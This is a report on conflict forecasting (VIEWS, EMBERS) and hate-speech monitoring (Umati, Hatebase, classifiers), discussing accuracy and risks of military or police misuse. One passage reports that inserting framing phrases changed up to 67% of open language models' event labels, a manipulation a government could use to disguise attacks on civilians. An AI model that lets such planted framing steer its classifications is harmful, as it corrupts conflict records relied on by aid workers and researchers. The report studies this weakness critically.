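*The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares reached that level, so at least 12 of the 19 were false alarms. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. ShapeFinder, a rival model that matches patterns in past violence, flagged eight squares. This is a single example, chosen by ShapeFinder's developers, but one would expect such blurring from a model that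 relies heavily on conflict history.

Models can forecast violence well with little data beyond records of past violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the location and timing of past violence. It beat the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used political and geographic data, in all three of Uppsala's categories of violence. The comparison used average precision, which combines precision across different levels of recall. VIEWS has changed considerably since 2020, so the result does not show that HydraNet would beat the current system.

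*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two general-purpose language models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, could forecast the next month of conflict in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran during 2020–2024. The models had to choose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, and estimate the number of deaths. One version of the test relied on the models' training alone, and the other added a summary of three months of news, measures of its tone, and weekly death counts.

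Without news, GPT-4 chose the right label 75% of the time in Sudan but only 17% of the time in Somalia. Its precision and recall for Sudan match those of a model that gave the same label every month, so the 75% is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Giving GPT-4 news and recent death counts reduced its average error for Iran from 176 deaths to 97, but increased it for Somalia from 326 to 363. Both models' training data may have covered some of these months, which would make their forecasts look better than they were. But they are several generations old, so their failures are poor evidence about current models.

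Language models may affect forecasts sooner by classifying the events that forecasts depend on. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave models descriptions of 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon. Four small open models matched ACLED's labels 62% to 79% of the time. Two models that the researchers trained on 81,104 African events matched them 94% to 97% of the time, but still treated state forces and other armed groups differently.

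Inserting phrases that cast an actor as illegitimate also changed up to 67% of the open models' labels in Cameroon and 34% in Nigeria. A government that supplied much of the news from a war zone could use this to make attacks on civilians look like battles, or the reverse. Because VIEWS counts only one type of violence, such errors would change both the data its models are trained on and the record used to evaluate them. Muki and Owolabi did not test the largest models, which might be less sensitive to wording.

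### What a forecast for one square tells an army

A grid square near the equator covers about 3,000 square kilometres, more than Luxembourg. A forecast that 20 people will die there next month does not specify the village, road or day, or which side will attack. An army already fighting in the area has casualty reports, patrols and its own plans, all more recent than the public data. On the Kenya–Somalia border in 2023, the VIEWS map would mostly have shown a commander where people had died the year before.

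A forecast of violence in a quiet square would be more valuable because it might reveal something the army had missed, but the models are weakest at these forecasts. For now, the most reliable VIEWS forecasts probably match what an army already knows.

Forces without people on the ground might gain more. A neighbouring state or a foreign military contractor could use the map to decide where to look more closely. An armed group might use it to guess where aid agencies would place supplies, since some agencies consult the forecasts. Both uses are plausible, but there is no documented case of either with VIEWS.

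By contrast, military interest in the data and methods is documented. *Fast forward*, a contest run by Canada's Department of National Defence, seeks models for forecasting "flashpoints and emerging threats" and offers up to ten teams $25,000 each. VIEWS compiled the training data and is helping to evaluate the models. PRIO says the partnership supports conflict prevention and does not involve operational use of VIEWS forecasts. Mittermaier and his colleagues work at a university of the German armed forces. Both cases are dual use in the civil and military sense, but neither is evidence of harm.

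A security service could do more with the method than with the published map. It could take the open code, add informants' reports or intercepted calls, and forecast for districts much smaller than 55 km across. Most of the added capability would come from that intelligence, and the service could probably build the forecasting software without VIEWS, but free and tested code would save it some work.

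### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A public forecast can be self-defeating if people act on it and prevent the violence, or self-fulfilling if their reactions make violence more likely. For instance, an army might send troops to a flagged district and local fighters might respond, or employers might leave and armed groups might then find more recruits.

In a simple model, a forecast's accuracy depends on how people react to it. Let *p*₀ be the risk of violence if nobody sees a forecast, *q* the published forecast, and *k* how strongly people's reaction changes the risk. The actual risk is then *p*₀ + *kq*, and the forecast is accurate only if *q* = *p*₀ / (1 − *k*). Suppose the risk would be 10% without publication. If the reaction reduces the risk, with *k* = −0.5, the accurate forecast is 6.7%. If it increases the risk, with *k* = 0.5, publishing a forecast of 10% raises the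 risk to 15%, and only a forecast of 20% would be accurate.

*k* is probably close to zero for VIEWS currently. Few people in a given square are likely to have seen its forecast, and the governments that use VIEWS have other sources. Hegre and colleagues also think it is more realistic to expect users to reduce the harm a conflict does than to stop it. Food that arrives early may save many lives without changing the number of battle deaths, which is all VIEWS predicts.

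The reaction could become stronger as organisations automate their responses. PRIO and the FAO are working on a conflict index that could help trigger payments before a food crisis, although the financing scheme had not launched when PRIO reported on it in February 2026. If payments depend on such an index, potential recipients have a reason to exaggerate violence, and a government that wants to starve a rebel region has a reason to hide it. Successful prevention could also cause later models to underestimate risk, because their training data would include warning signs that were not followed by violence.

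Nobody can measure these effects well without knowing who acted on which forecast. Researchers could compare squares just above an alert threshold with squares just below it, but VIEWS forecasts have no threshold. PRIO is discussing automatic alerts with the UN's humanitarian data centre. These alerts would make such a study easier, but they would also give armed groups a known threshold to stay under, which is the danger GESDA raised.

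### Should VIEWS publish everything?

Open publication has exposed the system's weaknesses. Outsiders could point out the blurring on the Somali border because they had the forecasts, and the challenge showed how well a simple benchmark can do. As with the country rankings, keeping the forecasts secret would withhold very little from an army, since anyone with Uppsala's public data can reproduce the 12-month benchmark in an afternoon.

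The argument against publication starts with the fact that VIEWS knows little about its users. PRIO gave the project the top mark for responsible data practices because it uses public information and handles no personal data. The mark covers privacy but not what an army or a ministry does with the results. PRIO gave it only two out of five for involving people from the affected countries, who bear the risk if a forecast is misused and may lack the staff to use it themselves. A village council, for example, probably cannot hire analysts to work with the raw data as a defence ministry can. False alarms could also do harm if they led aid agencies or traders to abandon a district.

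The case for publishing the forecasts seems stronger than the case against, at their current resolution and accuracy. They add little to what combatants already know, and small aid agencies have few free alternatives. The balance would change if VIEWS could predict outbreaks in quiet places, or if it began to use confidential reports from people living there. A mediator would value a reliable warning that a peaceful district was about to turn violent, but so would an army looking for signs of a coming rebellion.

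## EMBERS: forecasting protests in Latin America for US intelligence

EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates) forecast the city and day of a protest, who would protest and why, whereas VIEWS forecasts fighting by month in squares 55 km across. Naren Ramakrishnan, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, led the team that built EMBERS for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA called for bids in August 2011. According to Privacy SOS, a civil-liberties blog, it wanted a program that would alert the US military and intelligence agencies to the next revolution. Three teams won grants, and PBS's *The Inevitability of Predicting the Future* (2014) describes EMBERS as the winning entrant.

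In November 2012, EMBERS began issuing forecasts for Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. In *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) explain that Latin America suited the project because it has many protests, thorough news coverage and a growing number of social media users. They counted strikes and demonstrations about public policy as civil unrest, but not crime for private gain. For example, they would count a march against the government's failure to control a gang that stops buses to extort money, but not the extortion itself.

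### From tweets to alerts

By early 2014 EMBERS was taking in 200 to 2,000 messages a second. It collected tweets, news articles, blogs and Facebook event pages, as well as exchange rates and counts of people using Tor, software that hides a user's location and identity. None of the data was classified, though the team paid for some of it.

Software then identified each text's language and the people, places and dates it mentioned. If a tweet from 10 June 2014 proposed meeting "on Friday", the software would record 13 June. Places were harder to identify. Only about 5% of tweets carried coordinates, so the software also searched user profiles and the text of tweets for place names. News articles often mention several places, some of them ambiguous. "Los Angeles" could be in California, Argentina or Chile, and without other clues the software would choose the one in California because it has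 the most people.

Five models used the enriched data to produce alerts.

| Model | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, tweets, Facebook | Finds announcements of protests with a future date |
| Volume-based | Tweets, news, exchange rates, Tor use, event data | Estimates the chance of unrest from daily counts, such as uses of protest-related words |
| Dynamic query expansion | Tweets | Starts with a few words like "protest" and learns which other words currently go with them |
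| Cascades | Tweets | Measures how a topic spreads among followers and estimates the chance of a protest the next day |
| Baseline | Past protests | Repeats combinations of place, reason, group and weekday seen at least twice in three months |

Dynamic query expansion helped EMBERS detect protests over unfamiliar grievances. In 2014 it picked up Venezuelan protests about a toilet paper shortage, although nobody had listed the topic as a keyword.

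A final stage merged the alerts and removed duplicates. If a model had not produced a city or a group, this stage filled in the most likely one based on past protests. It could also replace an unlikely city with a nearby one where protests were more common, so some details in an alert were guesses. Another model predicted how well each alert would score and removed those with low predicted scores. Analysts could adjust this filter to get more alerts or more accurate ones. EMBERS emailed about 40 alerts a day without human review.

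### Scoring a forecast out of 4

MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, graded the alerts. Its analysts searched newspapers for protests that had taken place and compiled a monthly list, the Gold Standard Report. An alert that matched a protest on the list could earn one point each for date (*D*), location (*L*), event type (*E*) and the group protesting (*P*):

*Q* = *D* + *L* + *E* + *P*

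The date score falls from 1 to 0 as the error grows to seven days. In the basic version, the location score falls from 1 to 0 over 300 km. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, work through an alert for Brazil:

| | Alert | Actual protest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 March 2013 | 8 March 2013 | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Location | Curitiba | Matinhos, 84.5 km away | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
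| Event type | Civil unrest, employment and wages, non-violent | Civil unrest, housing, non-violent | 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.66 |
| Group | Education | Education | 1 |
| Total | | | 3.09 |

EMBERS sent this alert on 3 March and a newspaper reported the protest on 9 March, so the lead time was six days. The alert scored 3.09 out of 4, even though police who relied on it would have gone to the wrong city two days after the protest.

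MITRE's list contained many protests and EMBERS issued many alerts, so an algorithm paired them to give the highest total score. Under the basic rules, the alert and the protest had to be in the same country and no more than seven days apart, and the alert had to precede the first news report of the protest. An alert that named the wrong city could therefore count as correct, as could one issued after the protest but before any news report. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 km of each other.

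| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
| Quality score (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

EMBERS easily met IARPA's targets for lead time but fell short on quality at all three dates. Its precision is far higher than the few per cent typical of country rankings for mass killing, mostly because protests are much more common. The ten countries had hundreds of them every month, and an alert for almost any week in Mexico or Brazil would match a protest. Results also varied by country. In one month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues examined, Brazil had a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 1.0, while Paraguay had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.65.

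A fairer test compares EMBERS with a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the past three months. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher under the basic rules and a full point higher under the strict location rule. In 2013 it produced almost twice as many alerts with a perfect score. In quieter months, such as November 2013, the simple model did about as well. EMBERS was therefore most useful for locating protests and following unusual surges.

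EMBERS is not open to the public, so outsiders cannot check these results as they can check those of VIEWS. Verma, Sear and colleagues (2025) write in *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* that EMBERS's actual performance "is not publicly known". That seems too strong, since MITRE scored the forecasts and the EMBERS team published the averages. One of Verma's co-authors, Neil Johnson, led a competing team in the IARPA programme.

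### What EMBERS missed

In June 2013 a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS tracked their growth and spread between cities but did not predict their start. Virginia Tech's *EMBERS project recognized with Test of Time Award* (2025) lists these protests among the project's successes without mentioning that the system missed their start. The EMBERS team attributes the miss to the nature of spontaneous protest, since anger may build for years and it is hard to tell which of many provocations will bring people onto the streets.

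Problems with reading dates contributed to other misses. In early 2015 the team switched to date-reading software that did not support Portuguese, and adapted it by translating the Spanish rules. The adapted software could not interpret "catorze dias" (fourteen days) in a sentence about when demonstrators would return. EMBERS then failed to forecast the size of the protests against President Dilma Rousseff that March, which drew around a million people. In Mexico it forecast nationwide protests for 1 December 2014 but did not identify the cities, partly because it did not recognise the hashtag #1Dmx as a date.

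Brookings' *Forecasting and predictive analytics* criticises the designers for using a list of words rated for emotion without checking that the ratings held across languages and cultures.

The team also tested how much each kind of source contributed by removing it. The figures are changes relative to the full system.

| Sources removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
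| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Without social media, EMBERS would have caught a third fewer protests, but its alerts would have come earlier and been correct much more often. News and blogs provided most of the lead time, because organisers' plans tended to appear there. Precision also depended heavily on the settings. Removing social media raised it by 79%, and since precision cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 56% or less in this test, well below the 87% reported for month 36.

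### How much police would already know

The planned-protest model, one of the best performers, looked for protests that organisers had already announced. In *Planned Protest Modeling in News and Social Media*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2015) explain that large protests are more effective and that organisers can rarely gather a crowd without publicising a time and place. They found earlier announcements for 225 of the 288 protests they checked; 49 were spontaneous and 14 were unclear.

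Experts gave the model a few phrases meaning "plan to strike" or "call a march", and software found others with the same grammar. The final lists had 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets. The model searched for sentences containing both one of these phrases and a future date, and ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. On average, its forecasts were within 1.19 days and 45 km of the actual protest and came about four days before news reports of the protest.

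About 68% of EMBERS's alerts during Brazil's June 2013 protests came from this model, but the share of protests that were publicly announced may have been much lower. According to the 2015 paper, most of the later protests in that wave were unplanned, and the model did much better in Venezuela the following year.

A city's police force would learn little from such alerts, because it can read the same newspapers and Facebook pages and may have informants as well. Ramakrishnan told Goodman, in *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter*, that his team used "data anyone can get". On 26 June 2013, for example, EMBERS issued an alert for Fortaleza, where about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near a football stadium the next day. The police probably expected unrest, since the stadium was hosting an international semi-final during a national wave of protest.

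The alerts would be more useful to someone watching many cities at once, such as an interior ministry deciding where to send riot police. They also suited IARPA's intended users, foreign analysts who could not follow local news in ten countries. In 2014 the researchers told PBS that EMBERS played no part in day-to-day intelligence work. Two years later, a preprint by Muthiah and colleagues mentioned analysts "across multiple branches of government". Some wanted as many alerts as possible to sift through themselves, while others wanted a few reliable ones about a single country.

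### The Caracas alert of 18 February 2014

Muthiah and colleagues reproduce one alert in full. It forecast a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 by people in the business sector, over economic policy. EMBERS automatically added a summary listing the "major players", including students, President Nicolás Maduro and the opposition leader Leopoldo López. López surrendered to the National Guard at a demonstration in Caracas that day.

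Given the sequence of events, the alert is very unlikely to have contributed to the arrest. Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2014) dates the warrant for López to 13 February, after deaths at earlier protests, and describes the charges as apparently politically motivated. On Sunday 16 February, López released a video calling for a march and promising to give himself up there, according to Rappler's *Fugitive Venezuela opposition leader surrenders*. An Associated Press report in Business Standard, *Venezuelan opposition leader to turn himself in*, gave the march's destination, the Interior Ministry, and the colour supporters should wear. The government then banned the march and surrounded the plaza with police and guardsmen, according to The Tico Times' *Fugitive Venezuelan opposition leader surrenders at rally* (2014).

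The alert drew on an article from 17 February, so EMBERS cannot have issued it before then. It listed five similar warnings from the past 30 days, all from the last two days, which suggests that EMBERS was responding to López's own announcement. Nothing in the public record links the alert to the arrest. The recipients were American, and Maduro had just expelled three US diplomats.

The forecast correctly predicted the city and day, but the protesters were López's supporters rather than a business group. Global Voices' *Venezuelan Opposition Leader Leopoldo López Turns Himself in Amid Mass Demonstration* (2014) describes the demonstration as peaceful, although Kurmanaev and Pons (2014), in *Venezuela's Opposition Leader Detained on Anti-Maduro March*, report tear gas as the car carrying López tried to get through the crowd. If MITRE recorded a peaceful march by the general public, the alert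 would have scored between 2.3 and 2.7. The summary also dated one of Maduro's accusations to 16 December 2014, ten months in the future.

Even so, the alert shows that a system built to forecast crowd behaviour could attach a name to a protest it expected to be violent. López was a public figure, and David Mares, a political scientist on the team, told PBS that the law allowed EMBERS to follow foreign politicians but barred it from tracking US citizens and most other individuals. Mares made clear that the barrier was not technical, saying "We're not finding Juanito in La Paz," but "if we wanted to find Juanito in La Paz, we could."

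The design of EMBERS supports his remark. Every alert had an audit trail back to the original messages, and the cascades model recorded who followed whom on Twitter and who repeated whose posts. Analysts needed the audit trail to judge whether an alert was credible, but a police force could use it to identify the organisers, so the data behind an alert could be more dangerous than the alert itself. The Xinjiang police platform discussed later flags individuals directly.

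### Grievances and arrests

The EMBERS team defends protest forecasting as a way for governments to learn what people want. In the 2016 paper, Muthiah and colleagues argue that elections are rarely about a single issue and that answering a poll takes little effort, so neither shows how strongly people feel. Protesters give up time and take risks, which shows that an issue matters to them. If a government knew a protest was coming, it could deal with the grievance first, and the organisers might call the protest off, sparing everyone the disruption and the danger of violence.

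The team extends the argument to dictatorships, pointing out that authoritarian governments in Mexico, Brazil, Chile and elsewhere negotiated their way to democracy without civil war. Some political scientists think that dictatorships that could have compromised collapse instead because their rulers do not know what citizens really think. On this view, better forecasts could make a peaceful transition more likely.

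The argument has two weaknesses. It relies on protest taking effort and risk, but EMBERS drew partly on tweets, which take almost none. The alerts also gave the least detail about why people were protesting, which a responsive government would most need to know. They specified the city and day of a protest, but assigned its reason to one of seven broad classes, such as "Housing". The city and day are most of what a government would need to close the square, but it would need to know much more than "Housing" to meet the protesters' demands.

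Rulers also have strong motives to stop protests. In a 2015 paper, Muthiah and colleagues count 17 Latin American presidents who resigned or faced impeachment under pressure from demonstrations between 1985 and 2011. Dan Braha, a complexity scientist at the University of Massachusetts, told PBS that a democracy might respond to a protest forecast by changing its policy, but that Iran or China could "arrest people before it happens". A dictator who learned from a forecast that the opposition was weak might also see less reason to negotiate.

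The team accepts that non-democratic governments could abuse such systems. It favors transparent and accountable democracy as the remedy rather than a ban on the science, but that remedy offers little to people who live under a dictatorship now. Keeping EMBERS from hostile governments would also achieve little if, as PBS suggests, anyone with enough money and expertise could build something similar.

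*Future Protest Made Risky* (Grill, 2021) examined 53 papers on predicting unrest, including several about EMBERS, and found that protesters' perspectives were almost completely absent. The papers mostly treated protest as a risk for governments, police or companies to manage.

Arrests based on an EMBERS alert are a feared misuse, but there is no documented case. The events in Caracas suggest that a government might not need an alert, because López had publicly announced the time and place of his march before Venezuela banned it and surrounded the plaza. A forecast would help such a government more if it revealed unannounced protests, but EMBERS was worst at predicting those.

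### Protest forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Research on EMBERS continued after the IARPA programme, and the team extended it to migration, cyberattacks and traffic incidents. Virginia Tech quotes one of its leaders as saying that many companies now offer similar services. A later section covers the sale of social media alerts to police.

A recent model from Bolivia has a narrower aim. Protesters there often block main roads, which can triple food prices and keep patients from reaching hospital. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) forecasts whether a protest will block any of six major routes on each of the next seven days. The model combines seasonal patterns in past roadblocks with a numerical summary of the day's news headlines, which gives more weight to headlines about road conflict.

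They tested the news model on 1,762 days between 2021 and 2026. For forecasts one day ahead, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a day with a roadblock above a day without one) was 0.677, compared with 0.5 for guessing. SARIMA, a standard statistical model that used only the record of past roadblocks, scored 0.704. At seven days ahead, SARIMA scored 0.606 and the news model 0.578. However, the news model's probabilities were more reliable, especially further ahead, which matters to a haulage firm weighing the cost of a detour.

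At one setting, the model caught 78% of days with roadblocks, and 51% of its warnings were correct. Roadblocks occurred on roughly 40% of days, so warning every day would have been right about 40% of the time. At a stricter setting, 66% of warnings were correct, but the model caught 20% of days with roadblocks. The researchers chose the first setting using the same days on which they measured it, so its results are probably slightly too high.

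The forecast covers the whole country because more than 90% of headlines do not name the road. Police could not use it to find a blockade, let alone the people planning one. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti want to add forecasts for individual stretches of road, which would help both drivers and police. They warn against using the system to criminalise protest or replace dialogue. The warning is timely because Bolivian politicians have proposed penalties for blocking roads.

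In South Africa, the state-owned insurer SASRIA covers losses from civil unrest that ordinary policies exclude. Malinga (2026), in *AI helps SASRIA forecast national risks*, reports that SASRIA is working with the country's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research to find signs of unrest in social media and other data weeks in advance. A SASRIA executive acknowledged that the system cannot necessarily predict when people will destroy property, and gave no figures for its accuracy. He also noted that the constitution protects protest. An insurer has much more reason to warn shopkeepers than to seek arrests, but a state-owned one could also pass its forecasts to the police, though there is no evidence that SASRIA does so.

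Some researchers now map the groups behind unrest rather than forecasting its date. Verma and colleagues used data from about 30 platforms to trace links between online communities before the summer 2024 riots in British cities. They focused on Patriotic Alternative, a far-right group, and found that half of its 20 city-based chapters used Telegram. They do not claim to predict riots, and they suggest that city officials use such maps to start programmes of public deliberation. But a government could map a peaceful opposition movement in the same way to find which local branches and leaders connect the rest.

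## Hate-speech monitoring: from Kenya's Umati project to automated detection

Hate-speech monitors look for threats and insults against groups, because they expect such talk to increase before people attack one another. After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, ethnic violence killed more than 1,000 people and drove over half a million from their homes. Many Kenyans saw inflammatory speech as a catalyst for the violence, according to *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections* (Benesch, 2014). Politicians had called Kikuyu families in mainly Kalenjin areas "grass" to be cut.

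### Umati: people reading posts

The Nairobi research group iHub and the software organisation Ushahidi started Umati (Swahili for "crowd") in autumn 2012, about six months before the next presidential election. According to iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015), monitors read blogs, forums, news comments, Facebook and Twitter for eight hours a day. They covered English, Swahili, the slang Sheng, Somali and the languages of Kenya's four largest ethnic groups.

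Umati's monitors looked for what Susan Benesch, a scholar of incitement, calls dangerous speech, meaning speech with a special potential to catalyse violence. A statement qualified if it targeted people as members of a group and either called for harm or had one of three hallmarks: comparing the group to vermin, claiming that it was about to attack, or accusing it of spoiling the purity of the speaker's own group. The monitor then filled in a form and scored the statement from 1 to 3 on both how inflammatory its content was and how influential the speaker was. Any call to kill, beat or evict people scored 3 for content.

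| Content score | Little influence | Some influence | A lot of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offensive | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| 2 | Moderately dangerous | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| 3 | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |

A flow diagram in the same document swaps the two scores, so an obscure commenter's call to kill would be rated only "moderately dangerous". The monitors were also inconsistent. They filed several calls for forced eviction as merely offensive, and the team had to review the data again to correct them.

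Umati collected more than 7,000 statements in eight months. About 90% came from Facebook and only 3% from Twitter, partly because Kenyans on Twitter publicly ridiculed offenders until they retracted their statements or closed their accounts. The volume rose just before the vote in March 2013, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's online hate speech 'spiked' before March elections*.

In a second phase, Umati tried to automate its monitoring. By July 2015 software was collecting posts continuously, but the filter for discriminatory words and the program for sorting statements into categories were unfinished. Umati also ran in Nigeria and South Sudan and led to similar projects in Myanmar and Ghana, according to STS Infrastructures' *Umati*. iHub's research group ran from 2011 to 2017, according to *Umati* by Okune, Mak'Anyengo and colleagues (2018).

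### Hatebase: software matching words

The Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that works to prevent mass atrocities, launched Hatebase in March 2013. Hatebase combined a multilingual list of hateful terms with a database of "sightings", records of when and where a term was used.

The Sentinel Project's *Meet HateBrain* (2013) describes the first automated version, which collected about 7,500 tweets a day containing a listed term. Like EMBERS, it looked for place names in user profiles when a tweet had no coordinates, and it located 42% of tweets. It then applied rules based on wording, where words such as "define" before a term suggested that someone was discussing it, while "go back" suggested abuse. It also checked whether the author had used hate speech before. These rules settled 37% of cases without human help. Together, the two steps handled about 15% of the tweets fully automatically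 and produced roughly 750 sightings a day.

Hatebase recorded uses of a word regardless of the speaker's intent. If one Irish person jokingly called another a "bog trotter", that counted as a sighting, because it showed that their community tolerated the term. This is a reasonable way to study vocabulary, but a high count may partly reflect how members of a targeted group talk among themselves.

By January 2019 Hatebase held 738,000 sightings and estimated the probability that each text was hate speech, according to The Sentinel Project's *Pilotfish with Eggplant* (2019). The new software could also detect a text's language, which helped with words like "broad", which is an old slur for a woman in English but means "nation" in Breton. Hatebase closed in 2022, when its makers deleted its user data and kept the website as an archive.

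### When a rise counts as a surge

To detect a surge in hate speech, monitors need to know the usual level and be sure that the counting method has not changed. Umati's count depended partly on how many people were reading posts, so adding a weekend team would have raised it even if Kenyans had posted no more hate speech than before.

The Sentinel Project's *From Raw Data to Actionable Intelligence* (2019) sets no numerical threshold for Hatebase but recommends comparing periods of at least a week, because the software had only about a 20% chance of checking a given term on a given day. It also suggests comparing types of hate speech. If religious and ethnic slurs both double in the same week, the software may simply have collected more posts. If only religious slurs double, the rise is more likely to be real, and an analyst should look for an event that might explain it. Comparisons between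 countries are much less reliable, since most of the listed terms and sightings were in English.

### Classifiers in low-resource languages

Newer systems classify whole messages. One approach is to take a multilingual language model and train it further on posts that people have labelled. Another is to give a general-purpose model a definition of hate speech, sometimes with a few labelled examples, and ask it to classify a post. Both approaches are harder in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled examples.

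*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on tweets in 15 African languages, which native speakers had labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. The table shows results for the hateful class. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a model that flags half of the hateful tweets, and is right about half of the tweets it flags, scores 50. The agreement column shows how closely the labellers agreed, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

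| Language | F1, model trained on all 15 languages | F1, GPT-4o with 20 examples | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 88 | 80 | 0.55 |
| Tigrinya | 85 | 64 | 0.46 |
| Oromo | 80 | 73 | 0.63 |
| Amharic | 78 | 68 | 0.63 |
| Hausa | 73 | 41 | 0.75 |
| Somali | 33 | 45 | 0.46 |
| Yorùbá | 12 | 53 | 0.68 |

The trained model did badly in Yorùbá because it had fewer than 200 hateful examples to learn from. GPT-4o did much better. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer models also cannot reliably match labels on which native speakers disagree, and labellers disagreed most in Tigrinya and Somali. Some words also change meaning within a country. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

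Mixed language adds to the problem. Umati found very few hateful statements written purely in Kenya's ethnic languages, since most Kenyans online used English, Swahili or slang. *RideKE* (Etori and Gini, 2025) tested four models on Kenyan tweets that mix languages, and the best correctly classified their sentiment as positive, negative or neutral 69.2% of the time.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested whether five systems could rank hateful messages above harmless ones with similar wording in 11 languages. The systems ranged from a word list to two recent language models built for moderation. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, which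 widened the gap between languages.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Automated detection often flags members of the groups that hate speech targets. Sabadin and colleagues review research in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. In another study, a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Four models correctly judged harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", only about 18% to 40% of the time. Two of the review's three authors work for the company Tuteliq, but these findings come from independent studies.

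Performance also varies by language. *Explain the Flag* (2026) found that systems based on Claude and Llama both had lower precision in Greek than in English or French. Classifiers can also mistake political opinions for hate speech. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers on TikTok comments that language models had labelled. Comments about border control were four to five times as common among these classifiers' false alarms as in the test set, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. That result is tentative, because only about 11 test comments concerned border control.

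Most test collections contain a far higher share of hate speech than ordinary conversation, which makes classifiers look more precise than they are in use. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, avoided this by testing publicly available models on a representative sample of tweets from one day in 2022. In Kenya the average precision was 9.1%, although the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

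These errors can hide a real surge in hate speech or create the appearance of one. A classifier that detects 80% of hateful posts would miss 400 a week if it screened a million posts, of which 2,000 were hateful.

| Week | Hateful posts | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,000 | 2% | 1,600 | 19,960 | 21,560 |
| Hate doubles | 4,000 | 2% | 3,200 | 19,920 | 23,120 |
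| Harmless posts become more heated | 2,000 | 3% | 1,600 | 29,940 | 31,540 |

The classifier flags only 7% more posts when hate speech doubles, but 46% more when people argue more angrily about an election without becoming more hateful. A monitor who relied on it would probably miss the first change and report the second as a surge in hate speech. Having native speakers check a random sample of flagged posts each week would distinguish the two.

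### Whether online hate predicts violence

One in four statements Umati collected called for killing, beating or evicting people, yet the 2013 election was mostly peaceful. Separatists killed at least 13 people on the coast the night before the vote, but the violence did not spread. iHub concluded that online hate speech alone is not a reliable precursor to violence.

The peaceful vote does not show that the speech was harmless, because other efforts may have prevented violence. Churches, footballers and a paramilitary unit had campaigned for calm, journalists had played down inflammatory stories, and the International Criminal Court was prosecuting Kenyans over the earlier violence. Benesch considers it impossible to measure how much each effort contributed, and the size of any effect cannot be estimated from one election with nothing to compare it to.

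Online hate and violence may also rise together because something else causes both. HateLab, a research group at Cardiff University, found that most ordinary users who post hate after a trigger event stop within a few days, according to the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Novel research with real-world impact*. If a terrorist attack sets off both hateful tweets and assaults, the tweets may give no advance warning of the assaults.

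Two studies have tried to separate these explanations. In *Hate in the Machine*, Williams, Burnap and colleagues (2020) linked eight months of tweets to census data and police records in London, and found that online hate was associated with racially or religiously aggravated crime even outside trigger events. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted more attacks on refugees in German towns where more people used social media, and that the link weakened during Facebook or internet outages. The outages were unrelated to refugees, so this is fairly good evidence that social media contributed to the attacks.

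Both studies concern hate crime in countries at peace. They estimate average relationships and do not show how often organised killing follows a surge in hate speech, which someone acting on a warning in Kenya would need to know. A surge is good evidence of tension but weak evidence that mass violence will follow.

### What the posts reveal

The records behind a weekly count often contain names, even though the count itself does not. Umati's form asked for the speaker's name or Twitter handle, the exact words, a link, the group the words might offend and any place where harm was supposed to happen. As with EMBERS's audit trail, police could use the details that monitors needed to judge a statement to find the speaker, and a militia could use them to find people who might support an attack.

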